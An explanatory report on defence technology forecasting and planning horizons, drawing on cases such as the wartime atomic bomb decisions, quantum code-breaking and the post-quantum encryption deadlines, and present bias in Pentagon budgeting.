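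This suggests that planners should ask experts whether a technology will arrive and use trends to estimate when, at least where a measurable trend exists. The National Academies also warned in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that forecasters who rely only on past data expect gradual change and can be surprised by sudden change.

### The Army's STAR 21 study

The Army paid for a more official effort, the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992). Expert panels forecast progress in eight fields over the next 10 to 15 years, and the study also looked about 30 years ahead separately. Sixteen years later the Army's chief scientist asked how well the forecasts had done, and Lyons and colleagues put the question to the Army's own senior scientists.

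The scientists sorted 104 topics into five groups. The panels were roughly right on about a quarter of them, expected progress too soon on about a quarter, and were wrong on about a quarter. Nearly all the rest were developments that the panels had missed, and they had expected too little in only six cases. The overall grade was C. The panels' worst omission was the World Wide Web, together with the spread of wireless devices and personal computers. The Air Force did include the internet in a similar study, but it finished that study three years later, in 1995, when people were already using web browsers, which made the forecast far easier.

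STAR 21 also shows how much a study's measured accuracy depends on the scoring, since an official could truthfully quote any of three figures for it. If the developments it missed are counted, a little over a quarter of the topics were about right. Leaving them out, as Kott and Perconti did, raises the share to about a third. Giving credit for every forecast that named a real line of progress, even at the wrong speed, could raise it to about 70 per cent.

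Some of the grades are also out of date. In 2008 the scientists listed neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, among the technologies that STAR 21 had overestimated. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The panels were right about the technology but wrong about when it would arrive, and the reviewers marked them down a few years too soon. Some reviewers also listed developments as missed, including very small drones, that other volumes of the study had included.

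### Forecasters who expected too little

STAR 21's panels usually overestimated the speed of progress, but AI forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50 per cent.

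The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term political and economic questions. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

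A survey that year asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30 per cent and another quarter at about 81 per cent. It is fairly easy to check whether AI has solved one of these problems, so most of the gap probably comes from different views of how fast AI will improve.

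The misses of 2021 and 2022 both came from the same general progress in language models, so they are better read as one large error than as proof that forecasters always underestimate. Test scores can also overstate usefulness. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in one popular test 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training. But a planner who relied on either group in 2022 would have expected advances in mathematics much later than they came, and nothing in the superforecasters' good record elsewhere would have revealed the error.

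### Signals that are sturdier than dates

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence and found weaknesses in each. Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In one survey, experts' median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than their estimate for the full automation of labour, though the two milestones sound similar. Prediction markets need an event that somebody can check, which is usually narrower and easier to achieve than general intelligence itself, so their dates tend to be early. Models based on computing power often start from the capacity of the human brain, for which estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Extrapolating a trend works only if the trend continues.

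Nobody can yet check any of these methods against the event itself. The review therefore rates individual signals by how consistent and independent they are:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training AI | High | More computing does not guarantee more ability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Direction in which forecasts are moving | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a fair sample |
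| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | The pattern may break when methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a long way |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI |

These ratings are judgements, and a high rating does not mean the signal has predicted well. The third rating looks too generous. Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same news and often know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this risk of shared error elsewhere in the review.

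The first two have a practical advantage over dates because a planner can observe them now, for instance by checking whether a company has built a large computing centre. The same is true of other technologies. For example, the calcium shipments of 1947 were better evidence about the Soviet bomb than the CIA's "most probable" year.

### Turning dates into probabilities

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than having no forecast. For budget decisions, the dates that experts give are most useful when expressed as the chance that the technology will arrive within a given number of years.

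Suppose a planner asks ten experts when the first country will have a level 6 prototype of some weapon. The experts must all estimate the same event, or the planner cannot combine their answers. Each expert gives the number of years within which they think there is a 50% chance of it happening. One says 5 years, three say 10, three say 20, two say 40 and one says never.

Expert estimates are inexact, so the planner turns each one into a range of possible arrival times, each with a probability. A simple assumption is that the technology has a one in four chance of arriving in less than half the stated time and a one in four chance of taking more than double. The planner then fills in the other probabilities with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling are equal distances.

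| Expert's answer | Number of experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 10 years | 3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 years | 3 | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 40 years | 2 | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| Never | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | | 16% | 32% | 52% |

The middle answer on this panel is 20 years, but the ten answers together imply about a one-in-six chance that the weapon arrives within five years. A planner who heard only the middle answer might leave the weapon out of a five-year plan.

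The spread can be roughly checked against the record of past forecasts. If the halving-and-doubling assumption is right, about 24 per cent of forecasts should come within 30 per cent of the stated time. Fye and colleagues found about 38 per cent for shorter forecasts and 14 per cent for longer ones, so the assumption is too cautious for shorter forecasts and too confident for longer ones. Replacing "half" and "double" with "a third" and "triple" lowers the expected share to 15 per cent, close to the long-range record. The panel's chances then become 23, 36 and 50 per cent. Trusting the experts less raises the estimated chance of an early arrival, because their date could be much too late as well as much too early.

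Averaging does not remove an error that the experts share. A panel of AI specialists in 2022, for example, would have given percentages that were much too low. The method also counts an answer of "never" as zero, though a planner might prefer to enter a few per cent, given the mistakes made about jet engines in 1940.

Planners also need to revise the figures regularly. If the weapon has not appeared after five years, subtracting five from 20 to get 15 is not enough. The first set of figures gave a 16 per cent chance of arrival within five years and a 32 per cent chance within ten. The chance of arrival in the next five years is therefore the 16-point difference divided by the 84 per cent chance that the weapon had not arrived already, which is 19 per cent. That is slightly higher than the original 16 per cent, before the planner accounts for anything engineers learned in the meantime.

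## Comparing arrival with the planning horizon: the atomic bomb and quantum code-breaking

A planner who has estimated when a technology will arrive can use the date in two ways. In the *horizon test*, the planner checks whether the technology will matter within the years the organisation plans for. In the *lead-time test*, the planner checks whether the organisation must start now to have a response ready when the technology arrives.

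Comparing a technology's arrival with the planning horizon usually gives the same answer as comparing it with the time needed to respond. A weapon due in three years is urgent on either test, and one that is 40 years away and takes two years to counter can wait. The tests disagree when the technology is distant but the response would take even longer to prepare. A threat 20 years away lies far outside the Pentagon's five-year plan, but if the response takes 25 years, work on it should already have begun.

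The German army applied something close to the horizon test in 1942, when it gave up control of research that might have led to an atomic bomb. American officials are now applying the lead-time test to quantum computers. They have ordered government agencies to replace common forms of encryption, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break them.

### From $6,000 to a bomb programme

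When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is very hard to separate from uranium-235 because their weights differ by little more than 1 per cent. An explosion also needs a *critical mass*, which is enough material for the neutrons to hit other nuclei before they escape.

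President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to warn him that Germany might build a bomb. The Army and Navy gave the committee about $6,000 for materials so that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard could test whether a reactor was feasible. This was a seed project, and for nearly two years most of the American work was on producing power.

Most physicists at first assumed that a bomb would need slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 most readily, but a slow-neutron reaction blows itself apart before it releases much energy. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days that nearly pure uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons. They seriously underestimated the critical mass, but they had given officials a claim to check. The Americans were slower to see that fast neutrons would work.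 *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that as late as May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still describing slow-neutron bombs.

Britain set up the M.A.U.D. Committee to pursue the idea, and the committee reported in July 1941. Its report, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report*, contains most of what a planner would want. The committee estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and would be equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

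The committee wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief". It admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because anything less than a critical mass will not explode. It therefore proposed to spend in stages. Planning for the factory would start at once, but the large sums could wait until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

On these figures the bomb passed both tests. The war would probably still be going on at the end of 1943, and the committee warned that any considerable delay would put the weapon back by the same amount. It also argued that, even if the war ended first, no nation would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities".

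Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, received a draft in mid-July 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by Atomic Archive. They added Fermi and the chemist Harold Urey to the Uranium Committee. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Bush then had Compton's committee study critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results.

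Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October, and Roosevelt told him to speed up the research but to come back before building anything. On 6 November Compton's committee at the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission bombs might dominate military action within a few years. Roosevelt approved the bomb effort in January 1942, and the Army formally established the Manhattan Project in August. By the end of that year its managers expected to spend about $400 million and to start producing bombs around the end of 1944.

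The British estimates were badly wrong. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, roughly 60 times the report's £5 million at the wartime exchange rate. A bomb needed roughly six times as much uranium as the committee had thought, and the plants did not produce enough for one until the summer of 1945, a year and a half later than forecast. Germany had surrendered in May. A planner who knew the true date and cared only about the war with Germany would have had to reject the bomb on the horizon test.

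### The German army's decision of 1942

Germany began researching uranium as early as any other country. In April 1939 the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency, brought together scientists who became known as the Uranium Club. The Army Ordnance Office took over when war broke out in September. A few dozen scientists studied ways of separating uranium and built model reactors. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the project's budget over the whole war.

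A second route to a bomb appeared in June 1940. An American journal article showed that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, number 94, later named plutonium. Physicists could infer that plutonium would split much as uranium-235 does, and chemists could extract it without sorting atoms by weight. German scientists read the article, but the German army's research went on as before.

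By December 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and the German army was ordered to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, writes that Army Ordnance decided the uranium research could not influence the outcome of the war. It handed the work back to the Reich Research Council in 1942. His book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* gives the same reason, that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time.

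The physicist Werner Heisenberg still hoped to keep the research alive. In a talk to political leaders he described uranium-235 and element 94 as explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect", but he did not promise a weapon in time to win the war. In June 1942 he met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and military officials. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats Heisenberg's scepticism at this meeting as the end of the bomb idea. Walker stresses that Speer and others then gave the research strong support. Both accounts can be right, because the reactor experiments continued until 1945 but nobody built the factories a bomb would have needed.

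The three countries had these estimates when they decided:

| | Britain, July 1941 | United States, November 1941 | Germany, early 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive for one bomb | 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | "Presumably" 10 to 100 kg |
| How it would work | Two pieces of uranium-235, fired together | Much as in Britain | No worked-out design |
| When | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Three or four years, with an all-out effort | Not in time for the war |

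The German range for the amount of explosive needed included the amount used in the Hiroshima bomb, while the British figure was far too low. But the German army's report contained no calculation to support its range, so an official could not judge it.

### How much the horizon explains

In Walker's account, the planning horizon explains a great deal. He considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began to invest on a huge scale and the war made research in Germany steadily harder. He argues that the German scientists did as much as they could with what they had, so whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by "try".

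Popp and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function, so the army had no sound basis for any decision about one. The army's February 1942 report praised element 94 in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret papers, contained no work on it. The chapters also left out the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process on which a uranium bomb depends.

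In *The German Uranium Project*, the physicist Hans Bethe (2000) relied on conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded at Farm Hall, the house where it held ten German scientists in 1945. The recordings showed that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a critical mass, and Bethe concluded that Heisenberg had not worked on bombs during the war. Walker attributed the lapse to temporary confusion. The journalist Thomas Powers had earlier argued that Heisenberg understood the bomb well enough and deliberately killed the project. Popp and colleagues leave the scientists' motives open.

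Resources mattered too, but money alone did not rule out a German bomb, because Germany could afford one project of that size. It spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Popp and colleagues estimate was about as heavy a burden on its economy as the $2 billion Manhattan Project was on the American one. The rocket programme also relied on forced labourers, about 20,000 of whom died.

Materials were a harder limit. German industry made about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal in the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100,000 kilograms. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. If Germany had begun an aggressive project by about the middle of 1940, a few plutonium bombs might have been possible by 1944, with a very low chance of success.

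If the last useful moment to start was mid-1940, the army's 1942 decision to give up control of the project came about a year and a half after the chance had gone. A short planning horizon may also explain the earlier inaction. In the summer of 1940 Germany had just defeated France, and a weapon for 1944 seemed unnecessary. By 1942 the army needed weapons urgently and could not wait for this one.

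The planning horizon does not explain why nobody in Germany did the calculation. Frisch and Peierls did theirs in a few days, without a budget or an official request. An army that expects a short war has good reason not to build a plutonium factory, but it can still ask two physicists for a short calculation. The horizon therefore probably explains most of what the German army did in 1942, but less of Germany's failure to get a bomb, which also owed much to gaps in the physics and scarce materials.

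The army's forecast, at least, was right. The United States had far greater resources and faced no air raids, yet it did not have a bomb before Germany surrendered. The British committee reached a different conclusion partly because it considered the value the bomb would have after the war.

The Allies also had to consider when a German bomb might arrive, and in 1941 they had little evidence. The British committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, which is useful in reactors, and it thought its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist". Fear of a German bomb made an early start look prudent under the lead-time test.

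Better evidence was available in the open literature. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read them for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. No careful intelligence officer could have relied on this, since the papers might have been a deception. By 1944 the Manhattan Project also had too much momentum to stop.

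### How a quantum computer would break encryption

The harm from quantum code-breaking can begin before a suitable machine exists. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that adversaries could copy encrypted data today, store it and read it once they have such a machine. An organisation that waits until then to act may already have lost its most important secrets.

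Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key using *public-key encryption*. In the widely used RSA system, one computer multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result, which usually has more than 600 digits. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can read it. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a useful time.

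In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. The method turns the search for prime factors into a search for a repeating pattern. The number 21 is small enough to show the steps:

1. Choose another number, such as 2, and list its powers: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on.
2. Divide each by 21 and keep the remainder, which gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1. The list then repeats, so its period is 6.
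3. Raise 2 to half the period. Two to the power of 3 is 8.
4. Take the numbers on either side, 7 and 9, and find what each has in common with 21. The answers are 7 and 3, the prime factors.

If a starting choice fails, the computer tries another. Finding the period is the difficult step, because for a real key the list is far too long for any ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It calculates the remainders for the whole combination, then makes the possible results interfere with one another, as waves do. Results unrelated to the period mostly cancel out, and those that reveal it grow stronger. A closely related method breaks *elliptic-curve* encryption, the other common kind.

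Qubits make frequent errors, so a code-breaking machine would need many of them to correct one another. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take about 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the figure to under a million. The lower estimate brought code-breaking closer without any improvement in hardware, so a planner who tracks only the number of qubits in the best machine will miss part of the progress.

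The remedy is *post-quantum* encryption, which uses mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for it in August 2024. Agencies now have to find and replace every use of the old methods.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the lead-time test for encryption into a short formula. An organisation should act now if

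*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a machine can break the old kind. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the machine arrives before then, somebody can read a message that should still be secret.

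| | Long-lived secrets | Short-lived secrets |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, years of secrecy | 25 | 2 |
| *y*, years to replace the encryption | 10 | 5 |
| *z*, years until the machine | 20 | 10 |
| *x* + *y* | 35 | 7 |
| Lead-time test | 15 years too late | 3 years to spare |
| Horizon test, with a five-year plan | Machine comes after the plan ends | Machine comes after the plan ends |

Both cases can wait under the horizon test, but under the lead-time test the organisation with long-lived secrets should have started 15 years ago. A message it sends today must stay secret for 25 years, and a rival who has stored a copy can read it for the last five of those years. A message sent in year 10, just before the work is finished, is exposed for 15 years.

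Replacing encryption is still worthwhile for an organisation that starts late. It cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied, but each year sooner that it finishes leaves the rival with one year's fewer messages to read.

The three spare years in the other case are not guaranteed, because *z* is only an estimate. If it has the same halving-and-doubling uncertainty as the expert forecasts described earlier, there is a 36 per cent chance that the machine arrives within seven years, before the last of the old messages has lost its value. If the organisation uses up its three spare years, the chance rises to 50 per cent. A planner should therefore ask how much risk of exposure is acceptable instead of simply subtracting seven from ten.

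*x* also varies within an organisation. A submarine's design or an informant's name may need protection for decades, while an order to move a convoy may be worthless to an enemy the next day. Planners who use a single figure for every system will either rush the trivial ones or neglect the important ones.

Encryption also supports *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A rival cannot forge a signature until the machine exists, and stored data is not the problem here, so the comparison is mainly between *y* and *z*. But *y* can be very long for equipment such as a satellite if its makers built the old method into the hardware.

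Mosca's formula has no term for cost, or for the chance that a rival has copied the data and would use scarce quantum computer time to read it. A planner can use it to work out the latest safe starting date, but not how much the protection is worth.

### The American deadlines

The government's main deadlines date from June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, covers the most important civilian systems. As Kelley (2026), in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, reported, the White House budget office then told agencies to replace their encryption in phases and submit a plan. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a specialist's guide, sets these rules beside those for defence and intelligence:

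| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most important civilian systems | End of 2030 for agreeing on secret keys; end of 2031 for digital signatures |
| Department of War systems | Ready for the new methods, or out of service, by the end of 2030; using them by the end of 2031, with exceptions |
| National security systems, including those for intelligence and military command | 2030 for signing software and for ordinary network equipment; 2033 for cloud services, operating systems and specialised devices |
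| Government contractors | End of 2030, under a rule that officials have still to write |
| Other civilian systems | 2035 |

NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) supports the order. It classes RSA and elliptic-curve methods of any key size as deprecated after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

Secret-key exchange is to be replaced before digital signatures because rivals can store encrypted messages now and read them once a code-breaking machine exists. According to the specialist's guide, none of the June documents estimates when that will be. Officials set the dates by how long the replacement will take and how long the data must stay secret, so they could act without settling the argument about *z*, the time until such a machine exists. Setting dates this way also makes the work easier to fund, because a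 replacement due by 2031 fits into the Pentagon's five-year plan even if the machine arrives after the plan ends.

Meeting the deadlines will not protect every message. If an agency sends a message under the old encryption at the end of 2030 and it must stay secret for 25 years, it needs protection until the end of 2055. GAO reports that some experts expect a code-breaking machine within 10 to 20 years, or between 2036 and 2046 if counted from 2026, when the message would still need protection. A message that needs only two years of secrecy would be safe on the same forecast.

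Agencies may not meet the deadlines either. GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out the preparations it checked for. Some lacked staff who understood encryption, and some had no way to list the encryption methods they used or estimate the cost of the change. These findings come from the public version of a restricted report GAO issued in September 2025, so agencies may have made progress since. But the executive order provides no money and requires agencies to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Products also need official approval, which takes about 18 months or longer, according to the specialist's guide.

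### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

While agencies work on *y*, DARPA is trying to learn more about *z*. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in mid-2024, pays companies to show how they would build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than the machine costs. Independent specialists check their plans. According to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*, the initiative grew out of a smaller pilot with Microsoft and PsiQuantum.

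| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum award | Active companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine that it could plausibly build | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Produce a research plan, with the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
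| C | Work with the government to verify that the machine can be built and would work | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

The initiative has evaluated more than 20 organisations. Companies waiting for their next contract do not appear on the list, so a company's absence does not mean that it failed. In March 2026, DARPA invited new companies to apply, particularly those with approaches it had not yet examined (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026).

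The structure avoids the worst mistake of the hafnium programme, in which DARPA planned production before independent researchers had observed the effect. A quantum company must get its idea past outside reviewers before it can compete for the large awards. If all six companies in Stage C received the maximum award, that stage would still cost $1.8 billion.

DARPA now thinks it "more likely than not" that at least one company will build a useful machine by 2033. It reasons that the companies face different obstacles, so a problem that stops one need not stop the others. If the six companies in Stage C succeeded or failed independently, each would need only about an 11 per cent chance of success to give a 50 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Shared problems, such as a fall in investment, would make the overall chance lower than this calculation suggests.

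Planners should not use 2033 as the date for code-breaking, because a machine could be worth its cost in chemistry and still be too small to break RSA. An intelligence service might also run a code-breaking machine that no business could afford. GAO's range of 10 to 20 years is partly out of date, since the survey of 32 experts in its report dates from December 2024. Langan Riekhof and Lin name a code-breaking quantum computer in the next couple of years as an example of a possible strategic surprise. They do not give it a probability, but planners protecting long-lived secrets should start the work now even without one.

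### Weaknesses found by AI laboratories

In late 2026 another threat to encryption appeared that does not depend on quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

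The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe it in *The world is not ending*. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies said in a joint notice that day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies have not named the affected encryption methods or published how they found the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

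Planners now have to make *z* cover every way of breaking the old encryption, including mathematical attacks that run on an ordinary computer. If a rival has already found a practical attack, *z* is zero for the encryption methods it affects. The companies have responded by shortening *y*. They had expected to take several years to replace their own encryption and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

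## Weighing it against current wars and current equipment

Even a planner who can show that work on a technology should start now has to take the money from somebody else. In 2026 the competing demands include a war with Iran, ageing helicopters and every programme already in the five-year plan. Critics accuse defence organisations of *present bias*, which means giving current problems more weight relative to future ones than the organisation's own aims would justify.

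Planners are often right to put current needs first. A sensor due in 2040 cannot help a soldier who is in danger this year, and it may never work. But this preference can become a bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose a $2 million seed project would raise the chance of having a capability worth $1 billion in 15 years by ten percentage points. The expected gain is $100 million, or about $64 million today at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A planner who accepts those figures but spends the $2 million on something worth only $2 million now is discounting the future at about 30 per cent a year, a rate no defence ministry would openly adopt. Bias is hard to prove in any single case, however, because a planner can always dispute the estimated probability. Most of the evidence concerns the pressures on planners.

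### Pressures towards the present

Congress votes money one year at a time, so a ten-year project needs ten votes, and late budgets make each year harder. *PPBE, Technology Transition, and "The Valley of Death"* (Letts, Hyatt and McGinn, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 20 people involved in six American defence efforts. Staff on one programme said new money usually arrives about two months after a stopgap law ends, which leaves half a year to spend it. Congress then tends to cut programmes that have spent too slowly, even when its own delay was the cause. A factory that buys the same parts every month can plan for late money and possible cuts more easily than a laboratory that does not know when its experiment will work.

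The earliest research is also easy to cut because no soldier is using it yet. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for research of all kinds is 63 per cent larger than the fiscal 2026 total, but basic and applied research would fall by a fifth. Myers (2026), in *Army brings back ‘night court’ audit of programs, shifting more than $100M*, reported that the Army had revived a review in which leaders look for programmes to cut. The new round began in the summer with science and technology. Some of that work may have deserved to lose its funding. The cuts have fallen more heavily on the youngest ideas than on science and technology as a whole.

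Short postings also give officers less reason to start new programmes. Officers usually hold a Pentagon job for two or three years, and seven confirmed defence secretaries served between December 2006 and January 2025, an average of about two and a half years each. An officer who starts a new budget line will often have moved on before the first contract, at least 22 months later, and a successor will get the credit. This motive is plausible, but the dates alone do not show that officers act on it. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until January 2025, made uncrewed fighters his top priority even though they would not enter service until years after he left.

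Commanders have a formal way to demand equipment at once. Since 2004 a small Pentagon office, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, has found a service to pay for urgent needs. To qualify, a command must show that going without would risk unacceptable loss of life or the failure of a critical mission. A technology that might be needed in 2045 cannot meet that test. War also favours equipment needed now, on a larger scale. In April the Associated Press reported, in *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026), that the armed forces wanted more money for the drones and air defences they were using against Iran.

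Existing equipment supports factories, suppliers and bases in the districts of members of Congress, who therefore have reason to protect it. An official on the Air Force's uncrewed fighter programme told Letts and colleagues that the service had tried to move money out of upgrades for its older fighters. Congress refused, the official said, and the service had to find savings elsewhere, which affected the new aircraft. In 2014 the Air Force also proposed retiring the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft from the 1970s, and Congress blocked the plan for years.

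A similar argument is under way over the fiscal 2027 budget. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the E-7A radar aircraft and for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, while the House proposed $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapons. Lawmakers have motives besides jobs in such votes. Soldiers who had called on the A-10 in Afghanistan wanted to keep it, so a lawmaker who voted to keep it could support both them and the local air base.

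A technology that does not exist yet has no users, workers or bases, so hardly anybody loses when an official rejects it. New programmes therefore do better when they start within existing ones. The Army's TITAN, a ground station that will use AI to sort sensor data for targeting, began work in 2020 and 2021 with money from existing programmes. One participant thought that an entirely new programme would barely have started by 2024. The Air Force's uncrewed fighters also grew out of an earlier research effort, so they did not formally count as a new start. Congress can make officials pay attention to a technology that has no existing programme behind it, as it did when it ordered a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence, but ordering a study creates far fewer supporters than a factory does.

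### The Office of Net Assessment

For half a century, the Pentagon had a separate office for long-term thinking, the Office of Net Assessment. Created in 1973, it compared American forces with those of rivals and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015, so short postings were not a problem. The office had about a dozen staff, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

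On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and strengthen China's position in a future confrontation.

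Budget pressure does not explain the decision. A New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, at most one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had accused the office of wasting money and of failing to produce the net assessments it existed to produce. Fox News reported that Republicans also claimed it had played a part in the investigation of Donald Trump and Russia. Yang, too, thinks politics was part of the reason for the decision.

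The office had already been moving closer to current affairs. It survived an attempt to cut it in 2013. When Marshall retired, the choice of his successor reflected a wish to turn the office towards more immediate threats, according to The Independent. Hegseth restored it in October 2025, but with a smaller budget and lower standing, the Washington Post reported.

The closure is therefore weaker evidence of present bias than it seemed in March 2025, because the motives were mixed and the office was later restored. It does show that such an office has little protection. Governors and manufacturers object when a secretary closes a helicopter line, while the Office of Net Assessment had mainly its former staff and admirers to defend it. Donald Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation in October 2001 to promote new ways of fighting, and the Pentagon closed that too, five years later,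 while he was still secretary.

### Next-war-itis

Robert Gates, who replaced Rumsfeld in December 2006, thought the Pentagon had the opposite fault. In a May 2008 speech he complained of "next-war-itis", a tendency in much of the defence establishment to favour what a future conflict might require. The United States was then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates had spent much of his time as secretary trying to get equipment to the troops there.

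Roadside bombs were causing more than half of American combat deaths in Iraq. The standard light vehicle, the Humvee, rides low and has a flat underside, so it takes the full force of an explosion beneath it. A mine-resistant vehicle sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides. The technology was not speculative, since engineers in southern Africa had built such vehicles in the 1970s.

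In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. Officials at home sent Humvees with more armour instead. The mine-resistant vehicles cost up to $1 million each, and Franz Gayl, a civilian adviser to the Marine Corps, later concluded that those officials had seen them as a threat to the budget for a lighter Humvee replacement that was still years away.

Gates made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's most urgent purchase in May 2007, after he read in a newspaper how well they were protecting Marines. Output rose from fewer than 100 a month in mid-2007 to more than 1,000 a month by December. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion. The lighter vehicle reached its first Army unit in 2019, 14 years after the Marines' request.

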